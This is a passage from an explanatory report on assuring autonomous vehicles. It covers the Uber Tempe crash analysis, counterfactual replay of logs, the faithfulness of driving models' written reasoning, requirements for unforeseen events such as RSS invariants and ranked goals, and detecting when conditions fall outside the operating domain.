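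When the software finally recognised the danger, a third rule applied. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. The operator received no alert at the start of that second. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. If the danger remained after the delay, the software was designed to brake up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

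This account is detailed but incomplete in parts. The car logged its plan to slow gradually, but because of a communication delay, investigators could not tell from the log whether the slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

It is also unclear why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this in one passage to her crossing away from a marked crossing, but explains elsewhere that the software could identify pedestrians in such places and gave them no goal. The missing goal explains a wrong prediction about a pedestrian, but not why the software classified her as a vehicle. Engineers would have to examine how the classifier handled the sensor data to find out.

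Explaining the accident meant explaining the operator's behaviour as well as the software's decision. She told investigators that she had been using the driving system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Video showed her looking down from about six seconds to one second before the impact, and a television programme had been streaming to her phone account throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

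### Rerunning the log with a change

In counterfactual replay, engineers feed the recorded inputs back into the software, change one factor, and see whether the decision changes. They first need to check that a replay without any changes reproduces the original decision. Otherwise, they cannot attribute a different result to the factor they changed.

At Tempe, for example, engineers could let the software keep the woman's earlier positions when her classification changed. If it then predicted that she would cross the car's lane, they would know that discarding those positions had affected the outcome.

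The simulations in the NTSB's investigation were less selective. Volvo simulated how the car's original collision warning and automatic braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had disabled these features during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems.

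Volvo's result depends on several assumptions. The simulation used ideal sensors and had the woman walk in a straight line at a constant speed. In the successful runs, the slower car gave her time to walk clear, so she might have fared worse if she had stopped in the road. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the NTSB said the pedestrian feature could avoid or reduce collisions. A track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom gives the result some support. In that test, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

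Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake more than four seconds before it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists several changes in that version, including new path prediction and new emergency braking, and mentions others. The rerun is therefore evidence that the new version as a whole would have prevented this crash, but it cannot show which of the changes would have prevented it.

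That matters because some of the changes would have done little by themselves. Having the software assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road would have made no difference at Tempe if it still never classified the woman as a pedestrian. But the missing goal was still a fault, and could have caused a crash with someone the software did recognise as a pedestrian.

The braking rules also depended on one another. If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the alert and gradual slowdown would have come a second earlier, but the car still would not have braked hard, because hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had roughly 22 metres left and needed about 27 metres to stop, even if it braked constantly at its limit.

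If the software had also been free to brake hard to reduce the impact, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests the car would have hit at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. The impact speed would still have been that high because the software limited how quickly braking could increase. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With both changes, the estimated impact speed falls to the low 20s. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes, but they show how testing each rule separately could lead engineers to underestimate the rules' combined effect.

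A replay also becomes less reliable once the changed software acts differently from the original. The Tempe sensor data came from a car that did not brake. If the new software brakes four seconds earlier, the car is soon in a different place, and a simulator has to generate the sensor data it would have recorded there. The simulator also has to predict how other people would have reacted, which no log contains.

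Finally, rerunning one crash does not show how a change would affect other journeys. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. If engineers change the car so that it stops for the flooded road, they also need to rerun many uneventful journeys to find out how often it would now stop for a wet road.

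### Modular and end-to-end designs

The Tempe timeline is readable because Uber's software had a modular design, with separate steps for classifying objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion. Engineers had defined what each step passed to the next, so the log contained entries such as "bicycle" and "along the next lane".

An end-to-end driver instead uses neural networks, trained together, to turn sensor data directly into the vehicle's motion. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that the industry is increasingly adopting this approach, which lets developers improve the whole system at once without designing the interfaces between its parts by hand. A log from such a car can contain the images, the software version, the chosen path and the network's internal values, but none of those values has to correspond to "bicycle" or any other category an investigator would recognise.

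Replay still works on an end-to-end driver. Investigators can erase or move the woman in the images and see whether the path changes. They can then learn which parts of the scene affected the decision, but there may be no separate rule for them to correct.

Harel and colleagues doubt that better tools will close this gap completely. They expect that even if engineers can eventually extract the implicit rules of a very large network, those rules will not relate to the network's workings as source code relates to a compiled program. Editing source code and recompiling it changes what the program does, whereas editing a summary of a network's behaviour does not change the network.

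The Tempe crash also shows a weakness of modular designs. The software had measured the woman's earlier positions, but its rules excluded them when it predicted her path. A network trained end-to-end might have learned to use them, although nobody could have confirmed this by inspecting the network.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous environments, recommends placing a more analysable "governor" between a component that is hard to analyse and the rest of the system. For instance, a governor should check a learned classifier's output before that output controls a machine's movements. Uber's car already had readable rules for prediction and braking between the classifier and the brakes, but those rules were at fault. Reviewers can inspect a governor before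 the system operates, but they still have to do so and notice what is missing.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some developers of end-to-end driving systems try to make decisions understandable by having the model explain them in writing. In Alpamayo-R1, a vision-language-action model, a language model takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent movement. It then writes a short reasoning trace that links a driving decision to its cause, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. One trace from this family of models reads "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps." A second network, the action expert, then produces the car's path for about the next six seconds.

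NVIDIA built a set of training examples because it found the explanations in earlier datasets too loose. Some explanations contained only advice to be cautious, without naming an action. Others gave superficial causes such as sunny weather, or mentioned events that had not yet happened at the moment of decision, because the people or programs writing them had seen the whole video. A model trained on such examples can learn to write reasons that could not have influenced the driving.

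According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In simulation it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for better outputs, to improve the traces and their agreement with the actions. It reports a 37% improvement in that agreement, but this is a relative gain, so it doesn't show how often traces and actions agreed before or afterwards.

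Agreement between the trace and the path also doesn't show that the stated reason produced the action, because both could follow from the images. The model first draws its reasoning *c* from a distribution *p*(*c* | *x*), where *x* stands for the images and other inputs, and then draws its path *a* from *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*). Because the second step also includes *x*, the model can base the path on the images and make little use of *c*.

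Alpamayo's design allows this. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert has access to everything the language model has stored while processing the scene, including its representation of the images and the car's recent movement, as well as the written trace.

### Testing whether the stated reason matters

A trace is faithful if it reflects what led to the action. One way to test this is to keep the scene the same, change the stated reason, and see whether the path changes. Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving models. They deleted the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision by swapping in one from another scene, rewriting it, or negating it with a fixed template.

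A model may react to new wording even when the meaning is the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average movement of the path, beyond the effect of a paraphrase, as a percentage of the movement from blanking the cameras, calculated from their results:

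| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

ORION's figures come from a different set of driving scenes, so small differences between it and the other models mean little, but the overall pattern is clearer. Losing their normal text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing what the text said. All three changes of decision affected Alpamayo-1.5, but each had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting all its text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. This model seems to hardly need its written reasons to choose a path, although a contrary reason can push it off course.

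Comparing the two Alpamayo models also provides a limited test of reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues say the models share an architecture and differ only in their later training. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only from examples, so their results do not directly test NVIDIA's 37% figure. Alpamayo-1.5, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning, responded more consistently to changes in its stated decision.

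But it was no better at moving in the direction it stated. When Alpamayo-R1 stated left or right in its trace, its path ended on that side in 59 of 121 scenes (49%), against 46% for Alpamayo-1.5. The two tests' results may differ because many of the edits changed a decision about speed, such as whether to stop, while the second test measured only sideways movement. A model could base its speed partly on the text and its steering mostly on the images.

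These results do not necessarily mean that the models drive badly. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path ahead is clear" while a pedestrian is plainly visible, a safe car should ignore the text. A model that followed every edited reason would be easier to explain, but false text could also mislead it more easily. Manalu and colleagues therefore treat a larger movement as a sign that the model depends on the text, not that it drives better or worse. Investigators still have a problem, because a reason that the car would have ignored does not explain what it did.

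In another test, the researchers changed the scene instead of the text. For three of the models, they erased objects cited in the traces as reasons for the model's action, such as a stopped truck, along with their shadows and reflections. In the scenes they checked, the new traces no longer mentioned the erased object, so the traces did depend on what the cameras showed. But the path did not always follow the new reason. In one example, the stated direction changed while the path stayed almost the same. The researchers do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

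Manalu and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that models could still plan well without it. Because the study compares differently trained models, it cannot show whether a particular model used a particular reason.

Even an unfaithful trace can be worth recording. If the trace reads "clear road" as the car approaches a flood, engineers have a reason to examine the car's perception, much as the Tempe classifications directed attention to Uber's classifier. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests using traces for safety checks during driving, for example by comparing the stated decision with the planned path. On Alpamayo-1.5, a simple check of whether the two agreed on left or right would have raised an alarm in more than half of the scenes where the text named a side, which is far too often for a car that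 has to keep moving in traffic.

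## How can behaviour be specified and reviewed for events nobody foresaw?

An engineer writing a requirement usually starts from a condition, such as deep water across the lane, and states how the system must respond. This is impossible for a condition nobody has thought of. Harel and colleagues point out that other conditions are easy to imagine but hard to describe in today's specification languages. Even when engineers can describe a condition, they may not know how the system should respond.

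The usual answer is to write requirements that constrain the outcome or cover a broad kind of event, without naming the specific event. In an example from Harel and colleagues, an employer who wants to replace a cleaner with a robot could specify actions (where and how to sweep), objects (which kinds of dirt to remove) or results (how the floor should look afterwards). Specifying results covers kinds of dirt that nobody listed.

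For the flooded road, an action requirement might be "brake when the water detector responds", and an object requirement might be "stay out of standing water". A result requirement might be "stay on a surface that can bear the car and give its tyres grip". Only the result requirement covers a road that has washed away under a shallow puddle, but it is the hardest for the car to check before it gets there.

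Designers have at least four ways to write requirements of this broader kind.

### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that must always stay true, whatever happens around the system. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules built on this idea. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the legal duty of care and accept that no car can avoid every accident, since a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it. They aim for a car that never causes an accident and is cautious enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

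One of the rules requires a car to keep far enough behind the car in front to stop in time if that car brakes abruptly. The rear car does not need to identify the cause, which might be a dog, a burst tyre or a flood. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car at a safe distance may accelerate and brake freely within its limits, but a car that is too close must carry out a fixed response within a set reaction time.

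Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine the formula for the minimum distance. With simpler symbols, it is:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* the leader's speed and *t* the follower's response time. The follower may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, then brakes at *b* or harder. The leader brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the formula sets the distance to zero.

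Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the follower accelerates at up to 2 m/s². If the follower can brake at 4 m/s² or more and the leader at 8 m/s² at most, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If water on the road cuts the follower's braking to 2 m/s², the third term doubles and the distance rises to 95.5 metres.

A car that keeps a 40.4-metre gap because its software assumes good brakes, but can only brake at 2 m/s², would hit the stopped vehicle ahead at about 15 metres per second. The software would have followed the rule correctly throughout, but with the wrong braking rate.

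A difference in grip between the two cars matters more here than poor grip itself. If both cars could brake at only 2 m/s², the formula would give just 20.5 metres, because the leader would also take a long way to stop. Koopman and colleagues describe a leader that brakes hard on a cleared tyre track in the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. Measuring the road's average grip would not reveal this difference.

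RSS governs the distance between vehicles, but a team could write a similar invariant for the flooded road, requiring that the car always be able to stop within the stretch of road it has confirmed to be clear and intact. The RSS formula gives the stopping distance when the leader's speed is set to zero. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 65.4 metres, so it can stop before water that begins 80 metres ahead. If it brakes at only 2 m/s², it needs 120.5 metres and enters the water at nearly 13 m/s. It would have had to approach at no more than about 16 m/s to satisfy the invariant on that surface.

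An invariant therefore saves engineers from listing every cause, but they still have to list their environment assumptions, the statements about the world on which the calculation relies. Koopman and colleagues point out that the following-distance rule assumes the road's grip will not change suddenly, for example because of ice or a spilled load. It also assumes that splashes from a puddle will not weaken the follower's brakes, and that the leader will not stop faster than expected because a boulder has fallen in front of it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) includes a worked example with an assumption labelled "no comet", and notes that none of the explicit RSS principles corresponds to it.

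The mathematics can also miss cases. Koopman and colleagues found that the original formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it misses some collisions that happen before then. With the same speeds and response time, but with the follower braking at 8 m/s² and the leader at 4 m/s², the original formula allows a gap of zero, although the follower would hit the leader before its own brakes took effect. Their corrected formula requires a gap of about 1.9 metres.

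Always assuming the worst is impractical. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that a car which had to rule out every rear-end collision would need to treat each car ahead as if it had a racing car's brakes, and would leave extremely long gaps. Koopman and colleagues give figures for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second. If both have strong brakes and the surface is good, the follower needs a gap of about 40 metres. If the follower is on ice and the leader has good grip, it needs roughly 700. A car that always assumed the second case would keep that gap even on a dry summer day, which other drivers would not tolerate.

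### Abstract rules with separate definitions

Marron and colleagues propose giving machines general rules such as "When sensing danger, get away" and "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". A computer cannot follow these rules until engineers define which sensor data count as danger or as failing to understand, and what the machine does to get away or slow down. Because these definitions are separate from the rule, different machines can share a rule. To slow down, a car on a highway may reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle on a factory floor may stop at once.

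On the flooded road, the definitions might be:

| Rule | What could trigger it | What the car could do |
|---|---|---|
| When you cannot understand what is happening, slow down | Camera and lidar disagree about where the road surface is | Reduce speed gradually and warn the traffic behind |
| When sensing danger, get away | Water is moving across the lane | Take the turning before the dip, or turn round if the road is clear |

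Separating the rule from its trigger and action lets a regulator judge whether the rule is sensible without understanding lidar, while specialists check the other two. After an incident, engineers can change the trigger without changing the rule.

Clear definitions can still be wrong, like Uber's rule that held back the brakes for the first second of an emergency.

General rules can also conflict. The Japanese motorists who met the tsunami probably did not understand everything that was happening, but slowing down would have been a poor response. A designer who includes one rule to slow down when the situation is unclear and another to escape danger must decide which takes priority.

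### Classification by property

An abstract rule about danger is useful only if the system can classify things it has never seen as dangerous. Marron and colleagues favour an approach by Parsons and Wand in which engineers define classes, as well as objects, by their properties. In one example, a dangerous species is any living thing that has big eyes, has big teeth or can crawl. A snake recorded only as something that crawls at a certain location then counts as dangerous, even if the system has no class for snakes.

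For the car, engineers could define a "surface to avoid" as any part of the lane that has at least one of these properties:

- its depth is unknown;
- it hides the lane markings;
- it moves;
- other vehicles are turning back from it.

A flood would qualify, and so would wet cement, a mudslide or a spilled load of fish.

A definition broad enough to cover unknown dangers also covers harmless things. The dangerous-species definition includes a crawling baby, and the road definition includes a dusting of snow that hides the markings. Engineers could require two properties instead of one, which would reduce false alarms but might miss a still, clear flood on an empty road. They have to choose the properties, and how many to require, before seeing the objects that matter most.

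In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins recommend describing the operating context in broad categories first and adding detail only when the safety analysis shows a need for it. For example, a team could start with "moisture". Water on the driving surface or obscuring a camera matters, but whether it came from rain or a spillage may not. They also recommend first requiring the system to detect objects so that it can keep a safe distance, and requiring it to classify them only if the analysis shows that it must. A car that has to classify an obstacle before avoiding it may fail to avoid one it can't classify.

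### Ranked goals and responsibilities

Sometimes every available option conflicts with some goal. Harel and colleagues expect future systems to have many goals that can conflict. They give the example of a factory vehicle whose critical, expensive delivery may be at risk because of a safety issue. Marron and colleagues suggest that designers specify in advance which states are more desirable than others, so that the system can use that ordering when it plans.

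For the flooded road, a designer might rank the goals in this order: avoid injuring people, avoid damage, obey traffic rules, complete the journey, arrive on time. This ranking would allow the car to cross a solid line to escape rising water, but not to enter the water to save ten minutes. The same ranking would apply to a landslide, even if nobody had mentioned one.

Taken literally, however, the ranking would stop the car from ever setting off, because every journey carries some risk of injury and completing a journey could never outweigh it. Designers therefore need thresholds, such as a level of risk below which the other goals count. On the flooded road, stopping in the lane and driving on could both injure someone, and the ranking doesn't determine which is safer. The car also has to compare the two risks, which it can only estimate.

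Marron and colleagues distinguish goals from responsibilities. An autonomous taxi has the goal of taking its passenger to an address. If it is also responsible for the passenger's safety in general, it cannot simply cancel the trip at the water's edge and ask the passenger to get out. They compare the taxi to someone driving a friend in a foreign city, who would be expected to help the friend find another way to travel if they could not complete the journey. The taxi might take its passenger to a railway station or call another vehicle.

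Several parties may share a responsibility, or each may assume that another has it. Marron and colleagues ask whether the taxi, the taxi company, the executive or the executive's employer is responsible for getting the executive from a foreign airport to a meeting on time. In a flood, somebody must watch the weather warnings, decide whether to close the route, and collect a stranded passenger. Marron and colleagues suggest assigning such roles in advance, and even using formal verification to find gaps in the assignments. A missing assignment is easier to spot than an unknown hazard because the team can go through a list of existing people and organisations.

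### Other design principles

Marron and colleagues also describe abilities that could help a system to cope once it is in an unexpected situation. The table applies them to the flood:

| Principle | Possible use on the flooded road |
|---|---|
| Probe what is unfamiliar | Stop, then measure the depth with an extra sensor |
| Reflect on one's own state and history | Notice that the car has already turned back from this road once |
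| Look ahead in space and time | Use a roadside camera, or simulate whether the car can stop |
| Prepare alternatives | Keep a second route ready |
| Know one's own capabilities | Test the brakes after driving through a puddle |
| Use general knowledge of the world | Expect water to collect in dips |
| Gather information and learn during operation | Receive flood warnings and learn from other cars' encounters |
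| Mimic others | Turn round when the cars ahead do |
| Ask for help and accept it | Contact a control centre, or respond to a passer-by who waves |
| Communicate plans and share records | Signal the stop early and report the water |
| Negotiate | Ask the driver behind for room to reverse |

They compiled these principles from discussions with scientists and professionals, and extended them after a workshop for students at the Weizmann Institute of Science. They describe the list as preliminary and report no experimental tests, so a developer who adopts a principle still has to find out whether it makes a particular system safer.

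Some of the principles could make matters worse. Mimicry helps if the drivers ahead turn back, but a low car that follows tall lorries through the water may float. Probing by edging into the water might reveal its depth too late. A developer could test mimicry by simulating the same floods with and without it, as long as some of the simulated drivers make bad choices.

### Writing requirements that people can check

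General requirements easily become vague. For example, two engineers could build very different cars and both claim to meet the requirement "The car shall slow down appropriately when it does not understand the road." SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), guidance from a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, allows terms like "appropriate" because it covers many industries, but users are expected to describe and justify how they have interpreted such terms in their own case.

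Gaps in a requirement are easier to see when it follows a template, such as "When [condition], the [system] must [response] within [limit], unless [exception]." The team's requirement might become: "When the car cannot establish the height of the road surface at some point in its lane, it must begin within 0.5 seconds to slow to a speed from which it can stop before that point, unless braking would cause a collision from behind." The condition is not limited to water, so it also covers a sinkhole. A tester can check whether the car begins to slow within half a second. The exception is still vague because nobody has specified how the car should judge whether the driver behind would hit it, but reviewers can now point to the words that need work.

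A precise requirement can still be incomplete or invalid. In their safety argument templates, written at the consultancy Adelard, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain that developers can replace the claim that a system has some property with the claim that it meets a list of requirements only if those requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. The sentence about road height is fairly well-defined, but it is incomplete because a road can have the right height and no grip. It is also invalid if the car can meet it and still end up in deep water, for instance because its lidar registers the water's surface as the road.

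### Imagining worse conditions

A team can check its requirements only against events it has imagined, but it can practise imagining more of them. Marron and colleagues suggest picturing the system in a harsher environment. Developers of a car for a quiet modern suburb might picture it in a narrow medieval alley packed with tourists, and developers of a hospital robot might picture it on a factory floor. They then ask which of the new difficulties could also occur in the original setting. For the flooded road, a team might imagine a tidal causeway, where water arrives from the side and keeps rising. The team might then ask what happens to a car that stops at the edge of a flood and waits.

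Marron and colleagues also suggest mentally drafting a legal contract about the system's behaviour, since lawyers regularly choose terms that cover situations they cannot list. They further recommend studying famous failures and looking for anything in a simulation that seems too tidy. For example, if every simulated puddle is shallow and still, someone should ask about puddles that are deep or moving.

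People who did not write the requirements are often better at finding what is missing. Marron and colleagues propose challenging developers and their colleagues to create situations in which the system fails. Bloomfield and colleagues structure such challenges by recording "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. If the claim is that the car stays out of deep water, an example would be a night-time test in which it drove in. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. An example would be that every test used clear, still water.

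A reviewer can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe, and see how much of it the developers can answer. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops on defeaters with people from Britain's defence ministry and its research laboratory, and outside specialists from the United States and Germany. As a team answers the challenges, it adds claims and evidence to the safety case. It is harder to say how much confidence should remain when challenges are unanswered or only partly answered. Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for calculating this are a research topic, and in many cases reviewers have to judge whether the doubts still matter.

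### Arguing that the system is safe outside its domain

SACE gives this kind of review a place in the safety case. One branch of the overall argument concerns operation outside the conditions for which the developers designed the system. The top claim, G7, is that the system remains sufficiently safe there, and three claims support it:

| Claim | What developers must show | Question for a flash flood |
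|---|---|---|
| G7.1 | The system is aware when it is leaving its operating domain | Would the car register that the water is beyond its limits? |
| G7.2 | It carries out a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside | What does it do next, and is that the least risky choice? |
| G7.3 | It remains safe during every transition across the boundary | Could braking, handing over control or resuming the journey cause harm? |

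Hawkins and colleagues use a flash flood as an example of such an excursion. The driving function cannot handle the water safely, and the flood arises too suddenly for the car to anticipate and avoid it. The car may detect the problem only once its wheels are in the water, so evidence for G7.2 has to cover a car already in the water as well as one approaching it.

To support G7.2, developers describe the conditions outside the domain, identify the hazardous scenarios there, and show that their strategy reduces the risk to an acceptable level and that the system carries out the strategy. Hawkins and colleagues admit that a team can analyse only the outside conditions it can imagine, so the argument about unforeseen events still rests partly on a list of foreseen ones. They also allow the strategy to consist of principles or heuristics instead of one specific action. This could help with conditions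 the team did not imagine, but reviewers then have to judge the principles on examples and trust that they work in other cases.

The three claims also depend on one another. A car's plan for floods is useless if the car can't detect a flood. A team with strong evidence for G7.2 but weak evidence for G7.1 therefore has a weak argument.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Some risk will remain, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues observe that those who decide often do not bear the risk themselves. For a driverless car, automotive engineers judge the risk, but passengers and other road users may be hurt. SACE therefore requires developers to document which risks each group is willing to bear, and Hawkins and colleagues stress the need to explain why those risks are accepted.

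That makes the decision visible, but it does not mean that everyone affected has consented to it. A passenger can read a notice and decline the ride, but the driver behind, who may run into a car that stops for a puddle, has no such choice.

Technical parameters can hide such decisions. When engineers set the lead car's maximum braking at 8 m/s² in the following-distance formula, they accept a collision risk on behalf of everyone who follows a car that can brake harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that developers and regulators need to settle these values together. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* describes the values as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Reviewers should therefore ask who chose each number as well as whether the arithmetic is right.

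The safety argument may also be less certain than it looks. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the sources of uncertainty in safety arguments for AI-based systems in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They identify gaps that developers would have to close to reach a level of integrity comparable with conventional safety-critical systems, and propose extensions to existing methods which, in combination, "may go some way to reducing" those gaps. This modest claim does not support treating a finished safety case as proof that the uncertainty has gone.

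Burton and Herd use "assurance uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about how confident anyone can be that a system meets, or will meet, a claim. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) draws on their earlier work and argues that developers can restate this uncertainty as residual risk, but must address its root causes to reduce it. It also argues that operating in an open world calls for diligent monitoring in the field. For the flooded road, once the car is in service, the company should therefore keep looking for water encounters that contradict its safety case.

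A long safety case can even hinder review. *Understanding* (2026) warns that safety cases can become detached from the understanding people need to decide about deployment. A manager might approve a car because every step in the argument has a supporting document, without being able to explain what the car would do on reaching a flooded road.

### Does a general rule only move the difficulty?

The main objection to all these methods is that they only move the problem. The rule "slow down when you do not understand" is sensible, but someone still has to define what counts as not understanding, and an unforeseen event may fall outside that definition.

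Part of the difficulty is that when a hazard is rare, even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in every 10,000 wet stretches of road hides deep water. A trigger that responds to 99% of floods and only 1% of harmless wet stretches would produce about 100 needless responses for each real flood. If the response is a gentle reduction in speed, passengers may barely notice. If it is a full stop in the lane, the car risks a rear-end collision about 100 times for each flood it avoids. A team therefore has to judge the trigger together with the action, because a drastic action needs much stronger evidence than a mild one.

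Koopman and colleagues face the same objection in their own proposal, which divides the operating domain into many small "micro-domains", such as flat dry pavement or steep icy hills, and applies the following-distance rule with limits suited to each. Within a micro-domain, engineers can prove the distance safe under its assumptions. The uncertainty is then whether the car has selected the right micro-domain. They concede that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that the new form is easier to handle. The car can use prior expectations, for example by assuming patchy ice when the temperature is near freezing and rain has fallen recently, even if the car has detected no ice. They leave the mathematics for managing switches between micro-domains to future work.

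Their proposal also suggests a way to make slow driving the default. A developer could begin with a car that drives very cautiously in a wide range of conditions, for instance below 20 km/h, and allow higher speeds only where engineers have analysed and tested them. The car then has to recognise that conditions are familiar before it speeds up, rather than recognise that something is strange before it slows down. If an unknown condition matches no approved micro-domain, the car keeps driving slowly. The drawback is that the car must also drive slowly wherever its developers have not yet done this analysis and testing.

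This reversal still fails if the car wrongly matches a dangerous condition to a familiar one. The table compares how the four kinds of requirement would fare in three versions of the flooded road:

| | The car cannot identify the surface | The car mistakes deep water for wet asphalt | Shallow water hides a washed-out road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invariant:** be able to stop within the confirmed road | Works if an unidentified surface counts as unconfirmed | Fails, because the car counts the water as road | Works only if the car must confirm the surface under the water |
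| **Abstract rule:** slow down when you do not understand | Works if the definition covers this kind of doubt | Fails, because the car registers no doubt | Fails if the car treats shallow puddles as understood |
| **Property:** avoid a surface that hides the lane markings | Works if the markings are missing from view | Can work if the car checks the markings separately | Can work in the same way |
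| **Ranked goals:** put safety before punctuality | Helps the car to choose once it suspects danger | Does not help | Does not help |

None of the four works in every case, but they do not all fail in the same cases. In the middle column, the property rule can succeed because the car checks for lane markings without first classifying the surface. That advantage disappears if the software uses its "wet asphalt" label to fill in expected markings. Reviewers therefore need to know whether the data behind each trigger are independent of the judgement that the trigger is supposed to check.

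## How can a system tell that conditions are outside its design?

Software can check some limits of an operating domain, such as wind speed or visibility, by comparing a sensor reading with a threshold. Conditions that nobody anticipated have no threshold, so developers rely on detectors that measure how far the current situation differs from those the system has encountered before.

### Limits that sensors can measure

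Osborne and Hawkins consider it inevitable that a system will sometimes leave its operating domain, because its surroundings change and its parts degrade. In Activity 22 of SACE, developers analyse hazards outside the domain, for which they can use a method such as HAZOP or STPA. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that severe weather blows out to sea, where it loses contact with its base station. The drone needs to detect that it has left its domain and that landing may not be appropriate over water.

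Activity 23 covers how the system recognises the boundary. When no sensor measures the quantity that defines a limit, developers use a proxy. In one example, a car's domain has a maximum rainfall intensity. The car uses the rain sensor that controls its automatic wipers, and treats their switch to the rapid setting as the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch in lighter rain than the domain's maximum, so the car reacts early. The same proxy would work badly for the flooded road, because water can lie in a dip long after the rain and the wipers have stopped.

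Developers also add safety margins. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but uses a simpler wind limit of 12 km/h. The margin allows for sensors that are noisy, slow or drifting with age, but it also keeps the drone on the ground in a steady 13 km/h wind that it could have handled. Because the simpler limit doesn't include gusts, the developers would also have to show that gusts stay below 20 km/h whenever the wind is below 12 km/h.

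Some design domains have gaps. A system that looks for tumours in medical images may be suitable only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because its training data covered only those ages. A patient of 55 is then outside the domain, although some younger and older patients are inside it.

Delay matters as much as accuracy. Averaging several readings reduces noise, but it takes time. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needed 65.4 metres to stop, and the water began 80 metres ahead. That left 14.6 metres to spare, which the car covers in about 0.7 seconds. If the software takes longer than that to identify the dark patch as water, the car will stop in the flood.

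Near a limit, small changes in the readings could switch the system in and out of its domain many times a minute. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning stricter than the condition for leaving. The system might classify the drone as outside its domain when the wind reaches 12 km/h, and as inside again only after the wind has stayed below 10 km/h for five minutes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest biasing the hysteresis so that the system tends to recognise the boundary early.

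To check all this, developers consider four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. For each case they look for three kinds of error. The system may recognise the boundary too early or too late, it may report a boundary that isn't there or miss one that is, and it may hold on to its conclusion for too long or too short a time. That makes twelve checks. Two of them might look like this for the flooded road:

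| Case | Error | What could happen | What the team could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from inside | Recognised too late | The car identifies the water at 50 metres but needs 65 to stop | Detection distance for still, moving and muddy water, by day and at night |
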